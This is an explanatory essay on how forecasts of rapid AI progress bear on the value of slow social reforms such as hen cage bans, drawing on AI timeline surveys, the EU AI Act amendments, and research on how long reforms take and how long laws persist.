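# How rapid AI progress shortens the time for policy reform and competes with other issues for attention

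## Why AI timelines matter to campaigns on other issues

Many social reforms take years to win and then do good for decades. Fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made some reformers and their donors wonder how much of that good will arrive, and whether they should work on AI instead.

Suppose a campaigner plans to start work in January 2027 on a national ban on cages for laying hens, and expects the first hens to leave their cages eight years later, in 2035. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, reports forecasts from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) They gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs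 in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2033. After reading this, the campaigner can carry on as planned, switch to something that helps hens sooner, or work on AI instead.

### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky defined it by its effects, so a system that could only do science, but did it very fast, might count even if it could not do most human jobs. AGI would very probably count too, which is why people use surveys about AGI as a stand-in for surveys about transformative AI.

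Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that some writers use "transformative AI" for changes like those electricity brought, and others for changes like the agricultural or industrial revolution. A law on hen cages could easily outlast a change like the spread of electricity, but it is much less clear whether it would outlast something like the industrial revolution squeezed into a few years. The larger kind of change is therefore the one that creates a problem for campaigners.

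An *AI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, so it is a spread of chances and not a date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a good example. The median expert on its panel put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast gives a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so on this timeline the hen campaigner has better than four chances in five of getting there first. (The sum is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

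A timeline is "short" when most of the probability falls within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come close to that in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November 2026 they forecast a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If it did, a campaigner would have barely begun by then.

None of these groups is neutral. People who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The Institute's panel is broader, but it answered in April and May 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

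AI's effects would also reach hens later than the year given in a forecast. The survey of safety leaders asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Open Philanthropy, explaining its own use of the term, drew a comparison with 1810, when the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been more or less certain, although most of it had not yet happened. A reform could keep doing good during such an interval.

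*Lead time* is the time from starting work on a reform to its first benefits, including any delay after a campaign wins. Many campaigns to get companies to treat animals better take three to five years to make a difference, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025). *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) explains that one source of delay is supply. A company's suppliers may need slower-growing breeds, or birds from hatcheries that do not kill male chicks, and must wait until breeders or hatcheries can provide them. The Shrimp Welfare Project, by contrast, gives stunning equipment directly to shrimp producers, so the benefit can begin much sooner.

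*Persistence* is how long a reform stays in force and keeps producing benefits that would not otherwise have existed. If egg producers would have given up cages in 2045 anyway, a ban that takes effect in 2035 has a persistence of ten years, even if it remains law for a century.

### Who has raised the question

Much of the written debate comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for how to do the most good with their money or time. They put a lot of work into *cause prioritisation*, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or AI, before comparing the projects within each. They usually judge a problem by how much is at stake (importance), how little other people are doing about it (neglectedness), and how far extra effort would get (tractability). Mousa (2026), a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, points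 applicants to these criteria in a call for proposals on global health and transformative AI. People in this movement already accept that campaigners should be willing to change causes if another one does more good. Someone who campaigns for hens out of loyalty to a group, or because of a promise, may not accept that, and so will find the argument for switching less pressing.

Global health donors took up the question first. In 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* asked GiveWell, which recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness estimates, to give less weight to benefits far in the future because transformative AI might upend the world before they arrived. In January 2025, *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* called on both global health and animal groups to plan for that possibility. Later that year, *Animal advocates should respond*, written by a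 vegan who had spent over a decade in animal advocacy before moving towards AI work, begged other advocates not to carry on as if nothing had changed. Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, argued that ordinary projects now have less time to produce results, so funding them is partly a bet that AI will arrive late or change less than people expect. In March 2026, the effective altruism movement's online forum held a week-long debate on AGI and animals. The same year, the large funder Coefficient Giving cited shorter timelines as a secondary reason for spending faster on global health (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

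### The argument in five premises

These writers do not all make the same argument, and few of them set it out in full. Put together, the case for moving runs like this:

1. AI may transform society soon.
2. The reform pays off later than that.
3. The reform's benefits would not survive the change, or nobody would need them any more.
4. Work on AI achieves more per unit of effort than work on the reform.
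5. Effort and attention that go to one issue are lost to the other.

Therefore the campaigner should move effort to AI.

The strength of this argument depends on how much probability the "may" in premise 1 stands for. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. A chance of that size lowers the value of an eight-year campaign but comes nowhere near eliminating it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, potentially within a few years. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

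Premise 2 compares that timeline with the dates when the reform's benefits arrive, which depend on more than lead time. Charities can hand out deworming pills quickly, but part of the case for the pills is that treated children go on to earn more over many years. A short lead time therefore protects only the early benefits. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* identifies this kind of programme as one to be less excited about if AI is going to bring very rapid growth.

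In premise 3, a reform's benefits can disappear for opposite reasons. AI might eliminate the institutions that enforce the reform, or it might solve the problem so well that the reform is no longer needed. *The future will be weirder than that* (2026) presents close to the most extreme version of this premise. It argues that AI which replaces human judgment in every domain would leave today's politics without any force, and that nobody has yet described a world after AGI in which current law still applies. On this view, neither a cage ban nor the farm lobby that opposed it would survive.

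That is a strong claim, and it does not apply to every kind of project. One commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* pointed out that years could pass before transformative AI had much effect on the poorest countries, and that saving a life now might be worth more because the person could live into a richer and healthier world. Premise 3 may therefore hold for a cage ban but not for a vaccine, so anyone who relies on it has to justify it for each reform.

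Premise 4 is about the effort of a particular person or donor, so it is narrower than it looks. Those who attended the meeting behind the safety leaders' survey broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money. If they are right, a capable new worker may add more there than a new donation would, though a hen campaigner may not be such a worker. *Animal advocates should respond* is fairly hopeful. Its author doubts that the average animal advocate has the skills for technical research, but thinks people who have run corporate campaigns on animal welfare could run similar ones on AI.

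Premise 5 is nearly a truism for one person's working week, since an hour spent on AI policy can't also be spent on hens. But it could well be false for a funder with a growing budget, or for the public and newspapers. In that case, nobody has to give up one issue to make progress on the other, and most of the reason to move effort disappears.

### Undercutting and outweighing

The five premises give two separate objections to the campaign. AI *undercuts* a project when it lowers the project's own value, and premises 1 to 3 are enough to support this objection. AI *outweighs* a project when work on AI is worth more, even if the project keeps its full value. This second objection needs premises 1, 4 and 5, and does not assume that the reform's benefits would come too late or vanish.

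AI can greatly reduce a campaign's expected value without changing whether the campaigner should switch to AI work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a year's work on the cage ban would do 100 units of good if transformative AI never arrived, but there is an even chance that AI arrives first and wipes out the whole benefit. The expected value of the year's work falls to 50. The campaigner has reason to switch if a year of AI work is worth 200 and should stay if it is worth 20, but the same would be true if the ban had kept its full value. The loss changes the decision only when a year of AI work is worth between 50 and 100.

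If someone showed convincingly that the ban would survive transformative AI and that hens would still need it, the ban's figure would rise from 50 back to 100, but the figure for AI work would still be 200. Defenders of other causes direct most of their ingenuity at refuting premise 3, but refuting it does not by itself give anyone a reason to stay with their current cause. Conversely, proof that AI work achieves very little would leave the ban just as vulnerable to transformative AI.

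There is a further gap, because premises 1 to 3 do not lead to AI work at all. They tell the campaigner to avoid slow projects, and the obvious alternative to a slow project for hens is a fast one. *Animal advocates should respond* lists this among its options, under the heading of optimising harder for immediate results, though its author is less optimistic about it than about the others. Jackson Wagner, whose earlier comment resurfaced in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), thought that the idea "almost seems like parody": a funder becomes convinced that world-changing AI is right around the corner, and reacts by pouring money into quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence what is coming. (Wagner later explained that the remark was about giant donors more than individual ones.)

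The joke works only if money can influence the AI transition. A donor who thinks nobody can predict or steer that transition rejects premise 4, so it makes sense for that donor to fund quick improvements in welfare.

AI can also make a project more valuable. The same post for animal advocates discusses a suggestion from Benjamin Hilton, who had written about factory farming, that people could work to prevent a European Union ban on cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells). Such a ban could last for decades, so preventing it matters more if AI is about to make cultivated meat cheap. Work on AI might still be more important than this project.

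Both complaints rest on premise 1, but evidence that AI will come late weakens the claim that AI undercuts the cage ban more than the claim that AI outweighs it. AI undercuts the ban only if transformative AI arrives before the ban has done most of its good, so a delay of fifteen years could preserve nearly all of the ban's value. AI could still outweigh the ban after such a delay, because preparing for a distant change can be worth a great deal. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, whose timelines have shortened, thinks most of that work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long.

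## How fast AI is moving and how fast institutions can respond

Reformers who say that AI leaves them less time may mean that fewer years remain before a large change, or that more will change each year. An AI timeline is an estimate of when the large change will come, and someone can have a precise timeline without any view on how much will change each year.

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2033 but takes thirty years to spread through society. A ban on hen cages that takes effect in 2035 would come after the AI but still do good for many fairly ordinary years. Now suppose little changes until 2045, and the next five years bring as much change as the whole twentieth century. The cage ban would have ten years to work before the upheaval, but a five-year campaign started in 2045 would succeed, if at all, in a world that nobody had anticipated.

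Campaigners who have only a few years to achieve reform should prefer reforms that produce benefits early, and should start any slow ones at once. Starting early helps much less when AI is changing quickly, because a reform can go out of date soon after it passes. The ability to adapt helps more. Legislators can write laws that specify a result rather than a particular technology, or let an agency update the rules without a new vote. Governments can also try to slow the pace of change.

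### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine everything that people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, so that progress feeds on itself. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The United States launches the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

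MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people's thinking wouldn't speed up tenfold along with technology. If it did, the same history would simply happen faster. The second version of their thought experiment keeps technology at its historical pace but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would still hold elections every few years and diplomats would still need years to agree on treaties, but they would have a tenth of the waking hours to understand each new invention.

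They expect something like this because of how fast they estimate research effort will grow. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

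Even if AI's contribution to research grows 25-fold in a year, the total changes little while that contribution is small. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, the same growth raises the total thirteenfold in a year, from two units (one each from humans and AI) to 26.04 (1.04 from humans and 25 from AI).

Technology would not advance thirteen times as fast, because research has diminishing returns. Easy discoveries come first, and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling each year. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or nearly ten-million-fold over ten years.

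Research also involves physical work, such as building laboratories and running drug trials, that takes time however fast the thinking is. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these obstacles raise the required effort about tenfold, to a growth factor of roughly 10,000. Their conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand, and they conclude that a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not.

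The tenfold allowance is a guess, and a good deal depends on it. If some steps can't go faster at any price, extra thinking will not get around them. The estimate also begins only once AI can do nearly all the mental work of research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a group that gives careers advice, that superforecasters do not share many of these views. (On the other hand, superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, as Todd found.)

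The "century" is also an average across fields, which matters for reformers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine made no progress. For a campaigner for hens, a century of progress in mathematics might change little about the egg industry, while a century of progress in growing meat from cells would matter much more.

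If technology advances at ten times the old rate, a law that takes five years to go from bill to effect will lag fifty years' worth of technical change, as if a law drafted for the technology of 1925 had come into force in 1975. To keep the gap to five years' worth, legislators would have to finish the whole process in six months.

The two kinds of lost time can also combine. If the hen campaign runs from 2027 to 2035 and the tenfold rate begins in 2033, the campaign covers six years at the ordinary rate and two at the tenfold rate, or 26 years' worth of change.

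Rapid change is hardest on laws about technology. A rule that lists the kinds of AI system that need testing could miss most of the systems in use by the time it applies. But even fifty years' worth of change would not make every law obsolete. A ban on caging hens means the same thing whatever machine runs the barn. Reforms like this are safer until change affects something they depend on, such as the demand for eggs or the inspectors who enforce the ban.

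### The pace in 2026

People who disagree about what AI will do to society mostly agree that AI itself is improving fast. One of the best-known sceptics about rapid social change is the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In a keynote from July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Their accuracy shot up during that time, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. (A reliable system succeeds every time at a task it can do, copes when small details change, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair.)

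Others expect far more change soon. In May 2026, Clark (2026) predicted in *Import AI 458* that an unprecedented kind of technology could arrive within two years, along with more change than anyone alive has experienced. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and is helping to build the technology.

The century-in-a-decade estimate depends most on AI's ability to do research, and the evidence on that from 2026 is mixed. Employees of the leading companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reported first results from a test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks with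 easily checked results, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended tasks.

These are facts about AI itself. A tenfold increase in the rate of technical change would have to show up across much of science and industry. Neither side of this debate says it has begun, but they disagree about whether it will follow.

### Fast and slow laws on AI

AI laws give some idea of how institutions cope with a fast-moving subject, and a single European Union amendment contains examples of both fast and slow responses.

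The EU's 2024 AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems. The duties cover fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into products a year later. About five weeks before the first date, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to an amendment that postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

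The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and a year for the others. If technology changed ten times as fast as it used to, those delays would cover about 13 and 10 years of change at the old rate. According to the Danish standards body in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly because companies still lacked technical standards and guidelines explaining how to comply. The legislature had finished its work, but turning general duties into usable instructions was slower and had fallen behind.

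Illinois has a similar gap between passing a law and applying it. In July 2026 it became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits do not start until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The same EU amendment also included a ban that took effect much faster. It covers "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude or sexual images without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Council added the ban on 13 March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *Council of EU Adopts Key AI Act Amendments, Extends High-Risk System Timelines*. The ban began to apply on 2 December, less than nine months later. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever rule applies, according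 to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Several things probably helped. A prohibition needs far less technical guidance than a system of risk management. Hardly anybody wanted to defend these apps in public, and many politicians had personal reasons to dislike them. In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in, or had some association with, deepfake pornography. The EU could also attach the ban to a bill it was hurrying to pass before the August deadline. A reform without those advantages would probably take longer than nine months.

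Even this ban came into force sooner than it had much practical effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites on the ban's first day. The investigation also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using one of a real person. None of the sites rejected the photograph because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

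NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one site, under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Ireland's AI Office should play a leading part in enforcement because so many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but it was five months old. The Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still in draft, with comments open until January 2027.

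A test on the first day shows that a legislature can act in months and still leave enforcement for later. It can't show that the ban has failed, since regulators had had no time to fine anyone. Some laws speed up enforcement by setting a deadline. Shultz and colleagues point out that new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require the removal of such images within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline.

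### The view that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that talk of a compressed century leaves out most of what determines how fast society changes. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In the July keynote, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Narayanan and people with short timelines therefore agree on the size of the change but disagree on how many years it will take.

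On this view, a technology passes through four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to learn that they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. That change required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan thinks the equivalent stage for AI will take decades and has hardly begun, even among programmers, who took up AI early.

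Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, sees the same pattern in how people use the current tools. He told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*).

If this is right, farms, courts and ministries would keep working in roughly their present form for years after AI became able to do most jobs, so campaigners would have more time than AI timelines alone suggest.

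In their latest statement of the view that AI is a "normal" technology, Kapoor and colleagues still hold that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of adoption more than AI's capabilities will. They criticise AI company bosses who predict a compressed century for often ignoring organisational, regulatory and social obstacles. Slow adoption gives institutions time, but Kapoor and colleagues say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, and they are founding a research organisation to work on it. For example, they accept that drug trials take years and will delay cures that AI discovers, so they ask how to make trials faster.

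Critics have disputed the view on several grounds. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing. That wish may explain the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence of how fast factories or hospitals will change.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has a better argument. On this account the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it covers everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, the comparison with electricity looks weaker. An electric motor could not redesign the factory or retrain the workers, whereas AI of that kind might, and a new company could start with AI staff and skip the forty years of reorganisation. Ability still isn't everything. An AI that could run a perfect drug trial would have to wait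 to see what happened to the patients.

Narayanan acknowledges that he could be wrong. In the keynote, he says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that even this would quickly transform the economy. In the Capitalisn't interview *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, the host asked whether an arms race with China might override the factors that usually slow deployment. Narayanan answered that this was "absolutely something to worry about."

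The nudification sites show another limit to the view. Slow institutions hold back AI only where it has to go through them to reach people. A slow regulator can delay a new drug because the drug needs approval, but a nudification site can open without anyone's permission, so a slow regulator delays only the response. The sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, and no organisation had to rebuild itself first. According to Mantzarlis, at least two of them send photographs to a model that they label as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download and run.

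Both sides may therefore be right about different things. Hospitals, farms and government offices could take decades to absorb AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while uses that need nobody's permission spread in months. Campaigners would want to know which kind of use threatens their reform. Cultivated meat needs factories and faces regulators in many countries, so it is more like the drug. Large amounts of AI-written lobbying against a cage ban could come much sooner.

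### Whether AI could speed up government itself

Governments could perhaps use AI to keep up if technology moves faster, because AI can already read and draft text quickly, and a great deal of government work consists of reading and drafting. But much of the time between a bill and its effects passes while governments hold consultations, parties bargain, legislators vote, companies change their equipment and courts hear challenges.

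Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work before AI sped it up. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result are not shrinking, and may be growing. Nobody has measured how much of the work of legislation is drafting, but suppose it is also a third. If AI reduced drafting time to nothing, a law that takes five years would still take three years and four months. If technology changed ten times as fast as before, that period would contain about 33 years of change at the old rate, instead of 50.

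AI will also help people who submit claims, objections and consultation responses to courts and agencies. Narayanan notes that it has made lawsuits much easier to file, which means more work for lawyers. Courts and agencies could likewise have more submissions to handle, which would use up part of the capacity they gain from AI.

80,000 Hours asked MacAskill about a more radical idea, running the US Congress around the clock with members working in shifts. He thought this was very unlikely to come close to meeting the need, and agreed that Congress would probably take too long even to adopt it. He expects companies to hand work to AI much sooner than governments do, because governments have stricter rules on privacy and purchasing. Voters may also refuse to accept an AI's decision as legitimate, however good it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*,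 by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, likewise argues that even artificial general intelligence is no reason to expect a bureaucracy without people.

Some of these delays are easier to remove than others. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments can change their purchasing rules, make confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff in advance. They can do little about the length of a term of office or the years countries need to build enough trust to sign a treaty.

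A legislature could also start on laws before they are needed, so that even one that takes five years to pass is ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They propose rules on the use of resources in space that would take effect only after a trigger like this. For this approach to work, legislators have to predict correctly what the problem will look like, and somebody has to be able to tell when the trigger has been reached.

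Legislators are often reluctant to spend time on a problem that may never appear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that much of the preparation takes few resources, and that anyone who waits for certainty will be too late. This argument is fairly convincing for training civil servants, which would be useful even if the problem never appeared, but less so for a treaty that takes up years of diplomats' time.

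The remaining option is to slow AI progress. Clark writes that slowing down to give people more time would probably be good if anyone could do it well, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can gain valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo does not become the goal.

One method that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider is starting the intelligence explosion earlier. This could spread it over more years and lower its peak speed, because AI developers would have fewer easy improvements left to make all at once. Institutions would then have less time before the explosion but more time to respond during it. A legislature that struggles to keep up might welcome that, but a campaigner who was counting on AI arriving later, and whose reform would bring benefits in 2035, would be worse off.

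## How long reforms take to win and how long they last

A campaigner who expects a reform to bring its first benefits in 2035 will have done most of the work by then. If AI transforms society before then, the campaigner can't recover that effort, and the benefits may never come. The size of the loss depends on how far the reform has progressed and how much of its good would have come in later decades.

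### Five stages

Suppose the hen campaign goes well. From 2027 to 2030, the campaigner builds support by finding allies and winning over legislators. In 2030 the legislature passes the ban, with a phase-in that gives farmers five years to rebuild their barns. The first benefits come in 2035, when hens leave their cages. The last stage, persistence, could be much longer than the other four combined.

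If transformative AI made the ban useless in 2029, the campaigner would have wasted two years but could still put the remaining effort into something else. The worst time would be around 2033, when the campaigner would have put in all the effort needed to win and farmers would have paid for much of the rebuilding, but few or no hens would have benefited. If it happened in 2045, ten years' worth of hens would have benefited, and only the benefits from the ban's later decades would be lost.

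In practice, companies sometimes change before a law or commitment requires them to. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* reports secondhand that egg producers were building few new caged farms because they expected most growth to be in cage-free eggs. Hens then benefit sooner, but a campaign adds less because the industry was already changing. Conversely, when a very large egg buyer suddenly commits to going cage-free, producers may be unprepared, and the buyer may have to wait while they build. The campaigns that make the most difference may therefore be among the slowest.

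### Lead times for farmed animals

The same review estimates how soon each main kind of animal campaign could help an animal if all went well. American beef cattle are usually 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so most of the cattle that will supply beef over the next year and a half are already alive. If people eat less beef, the price falls first, and farmers raise fewer cattle only later. A fall in demand that comes less than 18 to 22 months before transformative AI might not spare any cattle.

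Chickens raised for meat live only four to six weeks, which suggests that supply would respond much faster. But breeders produce them by crossing purebred lines over four generations, and the breeding birds live for about 16 months (a figure the review's author got from the AI model Claude). After a sudden drop in demand, those birds would keep producing chicks until breeders retired them early. The author guesses that chicken supply would still adjust sooner than beef supply.

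Switching to cage-free housing takes months or years because producers have to refit large barns or build new ones. Switching to slower-growing breeds of chicken may take longest. Breeders must raise extra great-grandparents to laying age, then grandparents, then parents, before they can hatch more of these chickens for farms.

Equipment takes effect far more quickly. A machine that stuns birds with gas before slaughter helps from the day a plant installs it, as does a shrimp stunner on a boat or a hatchery machine that identifies male chicks in the egg. A few hatcheries and slaughter plants serve many farms, so one machine can affect a great many animals.

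A practitioner who works on corporate commitments replied that some of these delays have shrunk. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing birds for companies that signed the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards, so meeting further demand now takes about one or two years. Producers will not convert a barn that they have just filled with caged hens, but if the flock is near the end of its life, they could conceivably do so as fast as a slaughter plant could install a stunning machine.

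The practitioner also pointed out that companies often carry out their promises in phases. Many commitments in richer countries had a 2025 deadline, but companies started on them well before then. More recently, campaigners have agreed on smaller, nearer-term milestones, for example with the food company Kewpie in Asia. *The Tsunami is Coming*, an October 2025 essay by a long-time animal campaigner, says cage-free commitments often take close to a decade to mature, whereas *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* puts many corporate campaigns at three to five years. Phasing may explain the difference, since a company could move its first hens in year three and its last in year ten.

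A reform's phase-in schedule matters a lot if AI may arrive before the reform is complete. Suppose a company with a million hens moves 100,000 of them out of cages at the start of each year for ten years. If AI ends the benefit after eight years, the hens will have had 3.6 million hen-years outside cages. If the company had instead planned to move all its hens in year ten, they would have had none.

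The size of a reform's benefit matters as well as its speed. The practitioner noted that a chicken's breed affects its welfare far more than the method of slaughter does, so a breed change that takes two years could easily do more good than a stunning machine that could be used right away.

### Lead times for laws

Other fields show similar delays, and many more outright failures. In June 1927 Oregon's voters rejected a state income tax by 57.9% to 42.1%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 318-319, Progressive State Income Tax Measure (June 1927)*. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 304-305, Progressive State Income Tax Initiative (1928)* records that they rejected another version in November 1928. The state adopted the tax in 1930. Even counting only from the 1927 vote, which leaves out the earlier campaigning, the tax took about three years to win.

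Swiss campaigners get 18 months to gather the 100,000 signatures needed to force a national vote on changing the constitution, according to *Who decides, and how often?* (Geostrategy HQ, 2026). Voters have approved 26 of 237 such initiatives since 1891, or about one in nine. Lead times from successful campaigns alone therefore give an overly optimistic estimate, because they leave out the campaigns that failed. But a loss isn't always final, since Swiss voters heavily rejected a digital identity law in 2021 and narrowly passed one in 2025.

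How long a law takes to have an effect depends mostly on what people have to build or learn. Voters in Multnomah County, Oregon, approved a tax on high incomes in November 2020 to pay for free preschool, and the tax took effect in January 2021. Creating the preschool places takes much longer than collecting the tax. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but after the recent delay the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

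Some reforms lose most of their content after they win a vote. In 2014 Swiss voters backed immigration quotas, but parliament passed a mild rule about advertising jobs, with no quotas. A campaigner who stops work on the day of the vote may win very quickly but not get the reform.

### What happens to a law over a century

Oregon's income tax and neighbouring Washington's sales tax both proved hard to replace. Washington's voters overwhelmingly approved an income tax in 1932, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, and the legislature adopted a sales tax the next year. Goodman (2012), in *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven’t) Shaped Metro Portland*, calls the difference between the two states largely an accident of history. Eighty years later, proposing a sales tax was close to taboo in Oregon politics. The state's voters had rejected one nine times since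 the 1930s, according to the Tax Foundation's *Oregon Voters Approve Taxing Guy Behind Tree*.

Two states are too few to establish a general pattern. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for the same pattern in more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. The Marginal Revolution post *Persistence in policy* reproduces the abstract of his paper.

Persistence excludes whatever would have happened anyway, so measuring it requires knowing what would have happened to the same law if it had lost. Counting how many old laws are still in force would not have been enough.

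Freitas-Groff estimated this with a *regression discontinuity design*, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Picture one measure that wins 50.5% of the vote and another that wins 49.5%. They have almost the same support, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed the results. Across hundreds of votes this close, the winners and losers should be much alike except that the winners became law. If the winners are in force far more often decades later, passage itself is probably the reason. The study used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the line, which was usually 50%. (Economists use the method widely. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied it to local votes on land conservation, asking whether advocates go back to the voters after a win or a loss.)

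Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but the gap closed more slowly after that. A law that still makes a difference after thirty years is therefore likely to keep making one for a long time.

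Freitas-Groff extended the trend past the first century and estimated that a narrow win adds at least 100 years in force on average. Charity evaluators had typically assumed about five years. One reader objected that the five-year figure may be deliberately cautious because it also has to allow for benefits that fade while a law is still in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that a law's duration and the fading of its benefits are linked, and was open to using 50 to 100 years, but still thought that five to ten was too low by a factor of about ten.

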